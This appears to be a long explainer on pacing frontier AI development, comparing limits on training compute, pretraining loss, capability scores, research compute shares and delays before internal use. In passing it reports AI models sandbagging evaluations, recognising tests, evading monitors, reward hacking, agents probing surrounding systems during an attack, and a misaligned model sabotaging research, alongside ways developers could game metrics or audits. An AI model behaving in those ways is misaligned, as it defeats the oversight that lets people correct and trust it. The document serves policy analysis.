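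backslashN calls the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because a smaller run is easier to hide. Vladimir_Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He supposes that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If new methods have since cut the requirement threefold, a rival would still need 10^26 to match it. At the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would take more than nine months to do this. A covert project of that size would still need a large data centre, though its owners would need fewer chips every year.

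### What a FLOP count leaves out

Compute is harder to count in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Generating a token takes about two operations per model parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. If a model with 70 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens in each attempt at a task, each attempt uses about 5.6 × 10^15 FLOP, and the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow about 18 million attempts. If the developer generates ten attempts for every one the model learns from, generation accounts for about three-quarters of the compute. A developer who was allowed to classify that generation as inference could do more than four times as much training under the same limit. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of a training run, but inspectors would need an explicit rule for the discarded attempts.

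The same amount of compute may also produce different capability gains in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, but a cap on total compute counts both equally. The stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training only roughly corrects for this, since nobody has shown that it is the right figure.

A trained model can also give better answers if it reasons for longer. In the example above, generating a 10,000-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP, so the model could reason a thousand times longer and still use only about a millionth of its training compute. A training cap doesn't limit this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) illustrates how inference compute can substitute for training compute, but cautions that the amount of training compute it replaces could vary by task. A regulator therefore couldn't just add the two together. Scher and colleagues regard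 reasoning models as an early sign that developers may depend less on large training runs in the future.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model's FLOP count leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model, so a legal run can benefit from an illegal one or from one that predates the cap. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason. Dozens of models above 10^24 FLOP already exist, so distillation would be an obvious way to get a more capable model from a small run. Inspectors could look for it in the training data of runs above 10^22 FLOP, but they would not see the data for smaller runs.

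Developers could also split one large run into several, either by stopping below the limit and continuing to train the same model later, or by training several specialised models and combining them. Scher and colleagues apply their limits to each run and don't say how inspectors should add up successive runs on one model. The obvious remedy is to attach a running total of training compute to each set of weights, including the totals of any models merged into it. But this would work only if developers kept honest records, and no one would be checking the records of an unmonitored developer.

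A stricter definition of what counts toward the cap could close two of these gaps, the splitting of runs and the uncounted attempts in reinforcement learning, at least for developers under inspection. It could do much less about longer reasoning, which happens after training, or about distillation from models that are already public.

### Why advocates still use FLOP

A developer can calculate a training run's FLOP before starting it, from the model's size and the amount of training data. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but nobody can confidently predict these in advance. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* likewise says the main reason for FLOP thresholds in law is to identify potentially dangerous systems early, though it notes that the thresholds do this imperfectly.

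Inspectors can also check a FLOP total without seeing any code or data, because the number of chips, their top speed and the running time set a maximum. With 8-bit numbers, 1,000 H100s would need almost six days at full speed to perform 10^24 operations. An inspector who knew that such a cluster had run for only three days could be sure that it had not exceeded the cap. No capability test offers this assurance about a model that the inspector cannot examine.

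Although training compute can be easy to check, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and argues that compute thresholds should not directly determine high-stakes decisions. It favors using them to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny, as the European Union's AI Act does. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also describes these thresholds as an initial filter.

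A compute cap goes against this advice because it prohibits training runs based on compute alone. The disagreement is about whether examiners can recognise a dangerous model in time. If they can, a compute filter followed by tests is better, because it allows large models that are harmless. Scher and colleagues don't trust tests that come after training, and accept that their cap will block some safe models. Their case is therefore strongest for a temporary cap, used while nobody has a better way to predict danger.

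### Keeping the cap up to date

Governments could lower the cap on a fixed schedule. To offset a threefold yearly improvement, they would divide it by three each year, from 10^24 FLOP to about 3 × 10^23 after one year and 10^23 after two. Developers could plan ahead, and governments wouldn't have to renegotiate the limit every year. But the schedule would have to assume a rate of improvement. If the true rate were sixfold, the cap would still loosen in effect by a factor of two each year, or 32 in five years. If progress were slower than assumed, the cap would become stricter than intended.

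Any schedule of cuts would eventually have to cover training runs too small to monitor. After 4.2 years of threefold annual cuts, the cap would be 10^22 FLOP, and the unmonitored limit would have fallen from 10^22 to 10^20. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^20 operations in less than two hours. Scher and colleagues warn that if progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. A schedule can therefore delay superintelligence by several years, but probably not by the decades they think alignment may take.

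Regular review, as in Miotti's treaty, would let governments respond to evidence instead of relying on a forecast. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approved it. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, and either could block a lasting change. The technical body would also learn about algorithmic progress by testing models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, though it could miss improvements that a covert project kept secret.

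A cap could instead limit effective compute, which *Training Compute Thresholds* discusses as an alternative to raw FLOP. Effective compute multiplies the operations in a run by the efficiency of its methods relative to some earlier date. A run of 10^23 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient would count as 10^24, so the cap would tighten automatically as algorithms improved. But regulators would need to know how efficient each developer's methods were, and developers would have a strong incentive to understate this. Regulators could estimate efficiency only by measuring how well the resulting models performed, which would lose much of the simplicity that makes raw FLOP attractive.

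## Limits based on pretraining loss and measured capability

A compute cap restricts what goes into training, so it allows more capable models whenever developers find better methods. A limit on the result of training would avoid this weakness. It could use the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, or a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI and Anthropic published internal data on both in late 2026, while arguing over how to slow down.

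### How pretraining loss works

Suppose a model must predict the next word after "She filled the kettle to make some". It might give "tea" a probability of 50% and "coffee" 25%, and spread the rest over thousands of other words. If the next word is "tea", the loss for that word is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If it is "coffee", the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. A model that gave the right word a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

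For a text of n tokens, the loss is the average:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

The test text has to be new to the model, or the model could do well from memory. OpenAI uses its own unpublished code. *GPT 4.5*, notes on a conversation among OpenAI staff, quotes them calling this code their best test because they know it isn't available outside the company.

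### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures for models going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss. According to extracts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he knew the figures would help competitors but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 by the time OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right token was 37% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for the later models. Small changes in loss can therefore accompany very large changes in what a model can do.

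Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from compressing text better, which amounts to predicting it better. He expects more "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, where a model would typically give the correct next token a probability of about 50%. He doesn't know what these capabilities will be, and says developers may not be testing for them. He also expects models to recognise more often when they are being tested, and current auditing methods to work less well.

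Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the core of the proposal. Developers would set a first limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross it until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Developers would then agree on the next limit and milestone. The 0.68 to 0.70 window is a forecast of where new capabilities will appear, and Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be.

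He did name four difficulties, according to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

- Companies' losses are hard to compare with one another.
- Loss is detached from tests that people can act on. Nobody can tell from a loss of 0.69 whether a model could break into a bank's computers.
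- Loss doesn't register advances made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low loss can go, because some of any text is unpredictable. A programmer could have given the same variable several equally good names.

### How fast loss is falling

METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), came out two days later. It used OpenAI's figures for 13 models to fit two straight lines to loss against release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The fit excluded OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

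At the faster rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to the top of Pachocki's window in about five months. At the earlier rate, this would take almost three years. The timing therefore depends heavily on whether the acceleration lasts, and the evidence for the acceleration comes from less than a year of models from one company. Cotra and colleagues discuss what further data would help.

OpenAI may just have been catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of the figures, which is that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. If gw is right, the fast decline could end once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of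 measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. He also mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't explain a drop in 2026.

METR has since pointed out that capability indices show no matching break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's suggested explanation, that models differ in how much they benefit from producing many tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while benchmark scores may depend on thousands of tokens of reasoning. METR presents this only as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. The opposite happened in 2024, when growth in Epoch AI's index nearly doubled while OpenAI's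 loss was falling slowly.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and a reply to Pachocki. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and a limit on it could push them towards more dangerous training.

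His evidence on reinforcement learning comes partly from OpenAI's own models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the losses and the scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The table's last column adds public scores from Epoch AI, the research group whose index Anthropic adapted.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's index | Epoch's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
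| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | 138 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o1 and o3 had far more reinforcement learning and are much more capable. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but is less capable than o1 or o3. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have had to give up GPT-4.5 but could have built o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its capability but not a maximum.

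*Epoch AI*, a page of notes on that group's work, reports that most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are private and warns against comparing the index's scores directly with Epoch's. But Epoch's scores rank the four models in the same order, and the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is larger than the margin of error. Kaplan's argument therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic's private tests.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from this loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points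 a year gained by the best open-weight models overall.

Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Over two years, the best open models would gain about 14 points instead of 27. He isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models, or that it would hold if a limit left reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve models. Companies would then probably spend more on both, so progress could slow by less than half.

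This shift is also why Kaplan worries about safety. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever behaviour scores well, which can include cheating. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the tasks in which a model practises, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In OpenAI's account of the July attack on Hugging Face, training had similarly reinforced its agents' habit of probing the systems around them. A company barred from better pretraining might put more effort into checking its environments, but it would also have a reason to use many more of them.

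Larsen and colleagues think further work on existing pretrained models could plausibly produce an AI better at AI research than any person, which could then build more capable systems without crossing the loss limit. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws aimed at the scale of pretraining would become less effective as companies turned to reasoning at the time of use. He saw growing evidence that gains from pretraining were running out. OpenAI's figures for 2026 suggest that pretraining still brings gains, at least for now, so a limit would have to cover both pretraining and what comes after it.

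### Gaming the number and comparing companies

A developer can easily raise a model's loss without making the model less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to any Z in the test text. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z would make the average loss infinite, although the model could be extremely capable.

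An auditor would notice that trick at once, but a developer could easily construct a subtler one by training a model to reserve 7% of its probability, at every step, for a meaningless token. The probability of each real token would fall to 93% of its original value, which would add −ln 0.93, or about 0.07, to the loss. A model with a true loss of 0.69, inside Pachocki's window, would then measure 0.76. Anyone using the model could exclude the meaningless token without losing any capability.

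Larsen and colleagues would rely on technical auditors who read the training code and data. The auditors could also give a model that seemed suspicious extra training to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Some cases would remain unclear. For example, a company might have a legitimate reason to train its models to predict several tokens at once, which could also change the loss. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman also thinks manipulation would be easy. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could do it deliberately, but thinks most other measures would be even easier to manipulate.

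Even when companies report their losses honestly, the figures are not comparable, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 25%. The first treats the word as a single token, so its loss is 1.39 per token. The second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%, so its loss is 0.69 per token, half as much for an equally good prediction. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. He adds that people trying in good faith to agree on a common rule shouldn't leave it to competitors to explain why the rule is unfair to them.

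The remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, or to make an equivalent correction. Several OpenAI employees replied that this was not hard, and Ivanov did it for his 19 models. The companies would also need a common test text, since each now measures loss on its own code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble one. The third party would have to keep the text secret or, as Ivanov did, use material written after the models' training data ended. Ivanov's results barely changed when he switched between code, web pages and other text, which suggests the choice of text matters less than some critics feared.

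### Whether an imperfect limit is worth having

Under a limit on loss, researchers could keep inventing better pretraining methods as long as they didn't use them to train a model past the limit. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stockpile an overhang. If a company broke the agreement, or if everyone lifted the limit at once, developers could use the stored methods and quickly return to near the original trend. Rivals could also steal the methods in the meantime. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic raises the same problem.

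Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support even a simple version of the proposal, in which companies would train no models with a lower loss for at least the next few months, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. They argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that companies could improve a weak standard once it existed. They would support the rule much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

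Stein-Perlman is more sceptical, partly because nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. This is a serious problem for any scheme with milestones. Developers could probably tell when they had a good successor to chain-of-thought monitors, but being able to observe what a model was doing would not show that its goals were safe.

Kaplan would keep tracking loss but add a score for the finished model's overall capability, tests of whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures. Anthropic plans to give such evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Faisal reports that the measures could work alongside Amodei's suggestion that a company wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for its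 own AI research. Faisal also reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement.

### Limits on a capability index

Kaplan's example of an overall capability score is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI calculates it from nearly 40 benchmarks, using the statistical method of Ho and colleagues. The method borrows from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have sat different exams. In its standard form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

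1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. Models need not have taken the same tests, since each benchmark that two models share links them to the rest of the scale. Epoch fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

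A limit might forbid developers from releasing or using any model that scores above 165 until they have met a milestone. In Epoch's data, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The rule would have to state whether such a model was legal, because its score is below the limit but the top of its confidence interval is above it. The interval covers more than five months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

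The scale also changes over time. Epoch re-estimates all the scores whenever it adds results or benchmarks, and its published figures for Gemini 3 Pro differ by almost a point between two datasets. Regulators could freeze one version of the index, but its benchmarks would then saturate, with scores bunching near the maximum. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an a of 0.1, a model that improves from 140 to 150 raises its expected score from 50% to 73%. Improving from 180 to 190 raises it only from 98% to 99%, a difference that a few badly written questions could hide. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, once a standard benchmark, contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% by answering correctly. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, and companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

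Saturated tests are getting harder to replace, as Kinniment and colleagues found with METR's own tasks. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy warned more broadly, in a call for research proposals, that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role policymakers expect.

A legal limit would also change which test scores companies want. They now want high scores, which attract customers. Under a limit, a company close to the threshold would want a low score, and could get one by testing the model carelessly or training it to fail certain questions. A model might also do badly on purpose if it recognised the test and had something to gain. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes, partly from an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning, that GPT-5 was unlikely to have done this. OpenAI also answered a list of questions meant to show that the results weren't misleading. This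 method depends on readable reasoning and a cooperative developer, and Pachocki expects such auditing to become less reliable as models improve.

The main problem with a capability score is that it requires a model to test. For people who think a superintelligence might escape or deceive its makers during training, a score therefore can't replace a limit that applies before training starts.

### Compute, loss and index compared

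| Measure | Can developers know it before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it track danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the planned run | Yes, they can set a maximum from the chips and the running time | Poorly, and less well as methods improve |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly, by extrapolating from smaller runs | Only with access to the pretrained model and its training code | In part, but it misses reinforcement learning |
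| Capability index | No | Yes for released models, otherwise only with the developer's help | Best of the three, but an average can hide one dangerous skill |

Loss tracks danger better than compute does because it falls when methods and data improve, even if a run gets no bigger. This matters more now that Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Developers can also forecast loss quite well by training a series of small models, plotting how the loss falls as the runs get larger, and extending the curve to the planned run. A regulator could therefore refuse permission for a run whose forecast loss was too low. But the forecast would come from the developer, and a new method could make the real loss lower than expected.

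The measures that track danger better also require more trust. An inspector can bound a FLOP count without seeing the model, so compute is the most practical basis for a treaty between rival states. Loss and index limits suit a small group of companies that let auditors in, though the public may still see little of the evidence, as with Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment. A workable scheme among such companies would probably use all three measures, with a compute cap, a loss forecast before each large run, and tests of the finished model before anyone used it to build the next one.

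## Limits on the compute companies spend improving AI

Limits on training run size or pretraining loss still let companies accumulate better methods for later use. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that pacing works much better if it also slows the research behind those methods. A rule could do this by limiting the total compute a company uses to improve AI, whether for one enormous training run, thousands of small experiments or AI agents that write research code.

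Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also analysed limits on loss. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published by two of Lifland's colleagues in November 2026, sets out a detailed scheme to cap the percentage of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more capable). The cap would apply from the start, whereas IFP's proposal would move compute away from risky research only after a company crossed a danger threshold.

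### From logs to a published share

Each company would first log every job that runs on its chips, including the hours of chip time, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log would also identify the code and data, any AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job itself started. An auditor could then trace work through agents that launch other agents. For a customer's job, the log would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later feeds into training. It would also include the transcript, unless the company had promised the customer not to keep one.

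The company would then convert all its chip time into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. If one chip did the work of 2.5 H100s, an hour on it would count as 2.5 H100-hours. Setting the ratio too low for one type of chip would understate the share of compute used by the work run on it, so Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios.

Next, AI classifiers and human staff would sort the jobs. Compute would count towards capabilities research if it helped at all to make AI more capable, even if it also improved safety. This category would include experiments on algorithms and data, preparing training data, training models, and running AI models internally to support any of these. Idle chips, such as spares and newly delivered racks, would have their own category.

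The company would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It would also describe about 30 projects that it had not classed as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of the compute in that group had really gone to capabilities research, the chance that at least one such project appeared in the sample would be

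1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

At 5%, the chance would be 79%. Readers would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description of it.

An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen would first add the figures to the safety framework that California already requires large developers to publish, and later move them into financial reports or another channel where a false statement carries real liability. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures themselves.

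### A cut from two-thirds to a fifth

Dean and Larsen illustrate the cap with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

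The first two rows count towards the cap, so the capabilities share falls from 66% to 20%. A company with a million H100-equivalents could use 200,000 of them to improve AI, instead of 660,000. Its customers would get about two and a half times as much compute as before, and safety research would get nearly three times as much.

Progress would slow by less than the cut in compute suggests, because research also depends on labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which

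software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the same amount of labour, cutting compute from 66% to 20% would slow progress to (20/66)^0.45, or about 58%, of its former speed. But AI agents also run on chips. If they did all the research and the company had to cut their number in the same proportion, progress would fall to 30% of its former speed. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) suggests a similar relation, estimating that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival might do research only about 1.9 times as fast.

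A percentage cap also allows more compute as a company buys more chips. If the imaginary company tripled its total compute every year, after about 13 months a fifth of the total would be as much compute as two-thirds was at the start. To make the slowdown last, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or cap the amount of compute instead.

### The estimate of a year's delay

Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very fast progress driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. They think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place, such as MIRI's draft agreement. They published the post quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and say they are not very confident in any single detail.

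Such an estimate needs many assumptions, as the group's earlier modelling shows. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used their AI Futures Model to simulate a stricter rule that left 5% of compute for capabilities research. They assumed that the rule would begin once AI had fully automated software engineering, and that discoveries from safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. They used the median forecasts of two team members for the speed of AI progress without the rule. These inputs are informed guesses, because nobody has yet observed full automation of software engineering.

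The delay also depends on how much AI research needs large amounts of compute. METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, which would make restricting research compute more effective.

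In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute developers needed to invent 36 pretraining methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. Barnett doubts that compute caps alone would do much to slow such innovation. A 15% share of a million H100s would still be 150,000 chips, which at 40% of their peak speed could repeat DeepSeek-V3's whole training run in about 14 hours. But Barnett also found that the compute required for innovations that took significant resources doubled each year. A cap might therefore block more and more of the innovations that need a lot of compute, while blocking few of those that need little.

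### How far an audit could be trusted

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their scheme could verify a slowdown, because a cap that constrained companies would give them a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure, though this estimate isn't based on results from a working system. If 6% means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 15%, the most the cap allows, might be using 21%, which is 40% over the cap.

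Lifland divides the auditor's job into confirming that the chips in the company's records are doing what the company says and making sure that the company isn't using chips the records leave out. Better logs help only with the first task. Dean and Larsen are especially concerned about research on outside computers and capabilities research labeled as something else, since both can happen without anyone deciding to deceive the auditor. Executives could also lie, or a group of staff could hide work from them.

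In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) agrees that limits on resources are easy to measure and agree to, but thinks they "seem fairly easy to game". Leicht would combine them with safety standards that a company must meet before continuing, and with limits on the speed of progress. According to Lifland, though, almost any such rule would need the same audit. For example, a company could use unmonitored chips to evade a rule requiring approval for training runs.

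Some of the groundwork, such as disclosing how companies divide their compute, could begin without a cap. Anthropic already publishes this information. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers, and a verified disclosure would let competitors see whether it had. Larsen and Dean hope such disclosures would encourage companies to slow down voluntarily, because each could prove it was doing so.

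### What counts as capabilities research

A cap on capabilities research needs a definition of that research that companies can't easily get around. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, give three criteria for such a definition. Restricting the work it covers must slow AI progress substantially. The restriction must still do so when companies change or redescribe their work to avoid it. Experts should also largely agree on how the definition applies, even when they disagree about how useful a given project is for capabilities.

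The simplest definition that meets all three counts everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield make exemptions so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because outside access to AI models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

They would still rather count too much than too little. A company loses some of its allowance if the rule wrongly covers a harmless project, but if the rule wrongly exempts capabilities research, the company can expand that research without limit and the cap stops working. They don't worry about how the definition treats activities that use very little compute, because these barely change the total.

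However, a very broad definition would make safety research and capabilities research count against the same allowance. If the rule in Dean and Larsen's example counted all research, the company's share after the cut would be 31% instead of 20%. To get back to 20%, it would have to cut safety research or cut capabilities research further.

The exemptions that Westover and Sheffield call narrow safety activities and narrow product development are the hardest to judge. They suggest dropping one or both if auditors can't apply them reliably. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for instance, could make it both safer and better at research, so Dean and Larsen would count it as capabilities research. A company might also use the same AI coding agent to repair its billing software and its training code, so an auditor would have to classify each job separately. Dean and Larsen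 accept that they can't draw a sharp line, but they think its exact position matters little as long as companies can't use exempt internal compute to make AI much more capable.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

Lifland and colleagues avoid some of these judgements by setting minimum shares of compute for other uses. Their August 2026 proposal would require a company to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving no more than 5% for everything else. Raising the customers' share to 100% would create a temporary pause, which they think the US government could require with little preparation.

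Auditors would check that the company had published the results of its safety research and, with limited exceptions, the code. They would not have to decide whether the research was about safety. A company would have little reason to use this compute for capabilities research, because it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

But if companies had to publish everything, they might keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments, making the experiments less useful. Lifland and colleagues would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let auditors approve further exceptions. They would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do no harm even if companies in effect spent it all on capabilities research. They would raise the minimum towards 25% only after the arrangement had produced useful safety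 work without much progress in capabilities.

It is less obvious whether the compute for safety research should come from customers or from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two in an economic model. Taking compute from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time, but it also delays the better models customers would eventually get. If customers would gain a lot from those models, it is better to take the compute from customers now. Otherwise, some should come from capabilities research too.

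In Gan's model, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and an assumed 25% chance to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point in either case. This weakens the case for a cap if extra compute produces safety knowledge as reliably as the model assumes. A cap would matter more if safety researchers mainly needed time, or if governments needed time to prepare.

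Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that a constant share also has the drawback of gaining most of its time while AI is still relatively weak. They would rather gain time later, when mistakes would be more dangerous and AI systems could help more with safety research. They would therefore ideally limit the risk itself, as estimated by outside assessors, but they think this is harder to do well.

### Delays before a new model can do AI research

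Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies should use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. A company could sell a new model immediately, but its own researchers would have to work with an older one. This puts more of the slowdown on AI research, where Lifland and colleagues want it.

The delay matters most if AI begins to improve itself quickly, because a nine-month wait would allow little more than one generation of models a year. At today's rate of progress, researchers would always be using tools nine months out of date. If progress became ten times faster, their tools would be as outdated as seven-and-a-half-year-old tools would be at today's rate. People who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly therefore have less reason to oppose the rule, because they should expect it to have little effect.

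The public would also get new models before companies used them for internal research, giving society more time to respond. And a misaligned model would have to wait before it could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. But auditors would need to see what each model was doing and decide whether it was helping with AI research. Lifland and colleagues would prefer exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, unless companies could exploit them too easily.

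Amodei calls his version a waiting period, and its effect would depend on its length. A 30-day wait would still allow about 12 generations of models a year if companies could build them that fast.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, prefers blocking a company's internal use of new models to moving its compute elsewhere. elifland and romeo (2026) reply in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that compute caps are about as good or slightly better, though they might change their minds. They would ideally combine a cap with a delay on internal use, because the cap slows progress immediately and the delay works better in the long run. They also consider a freeze, under which companies could never use models above a chosen level of capability for AI research.

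A California bill introduced in December 2026, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), would impose both a cap and a delay starting in April 2027. It would apply to companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. For a set period after last changing a model's weights, a company could not use the model to automate frontier AI research, but could train it further, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security. The bill leaves the cap's percentage and the length of the delay blank.

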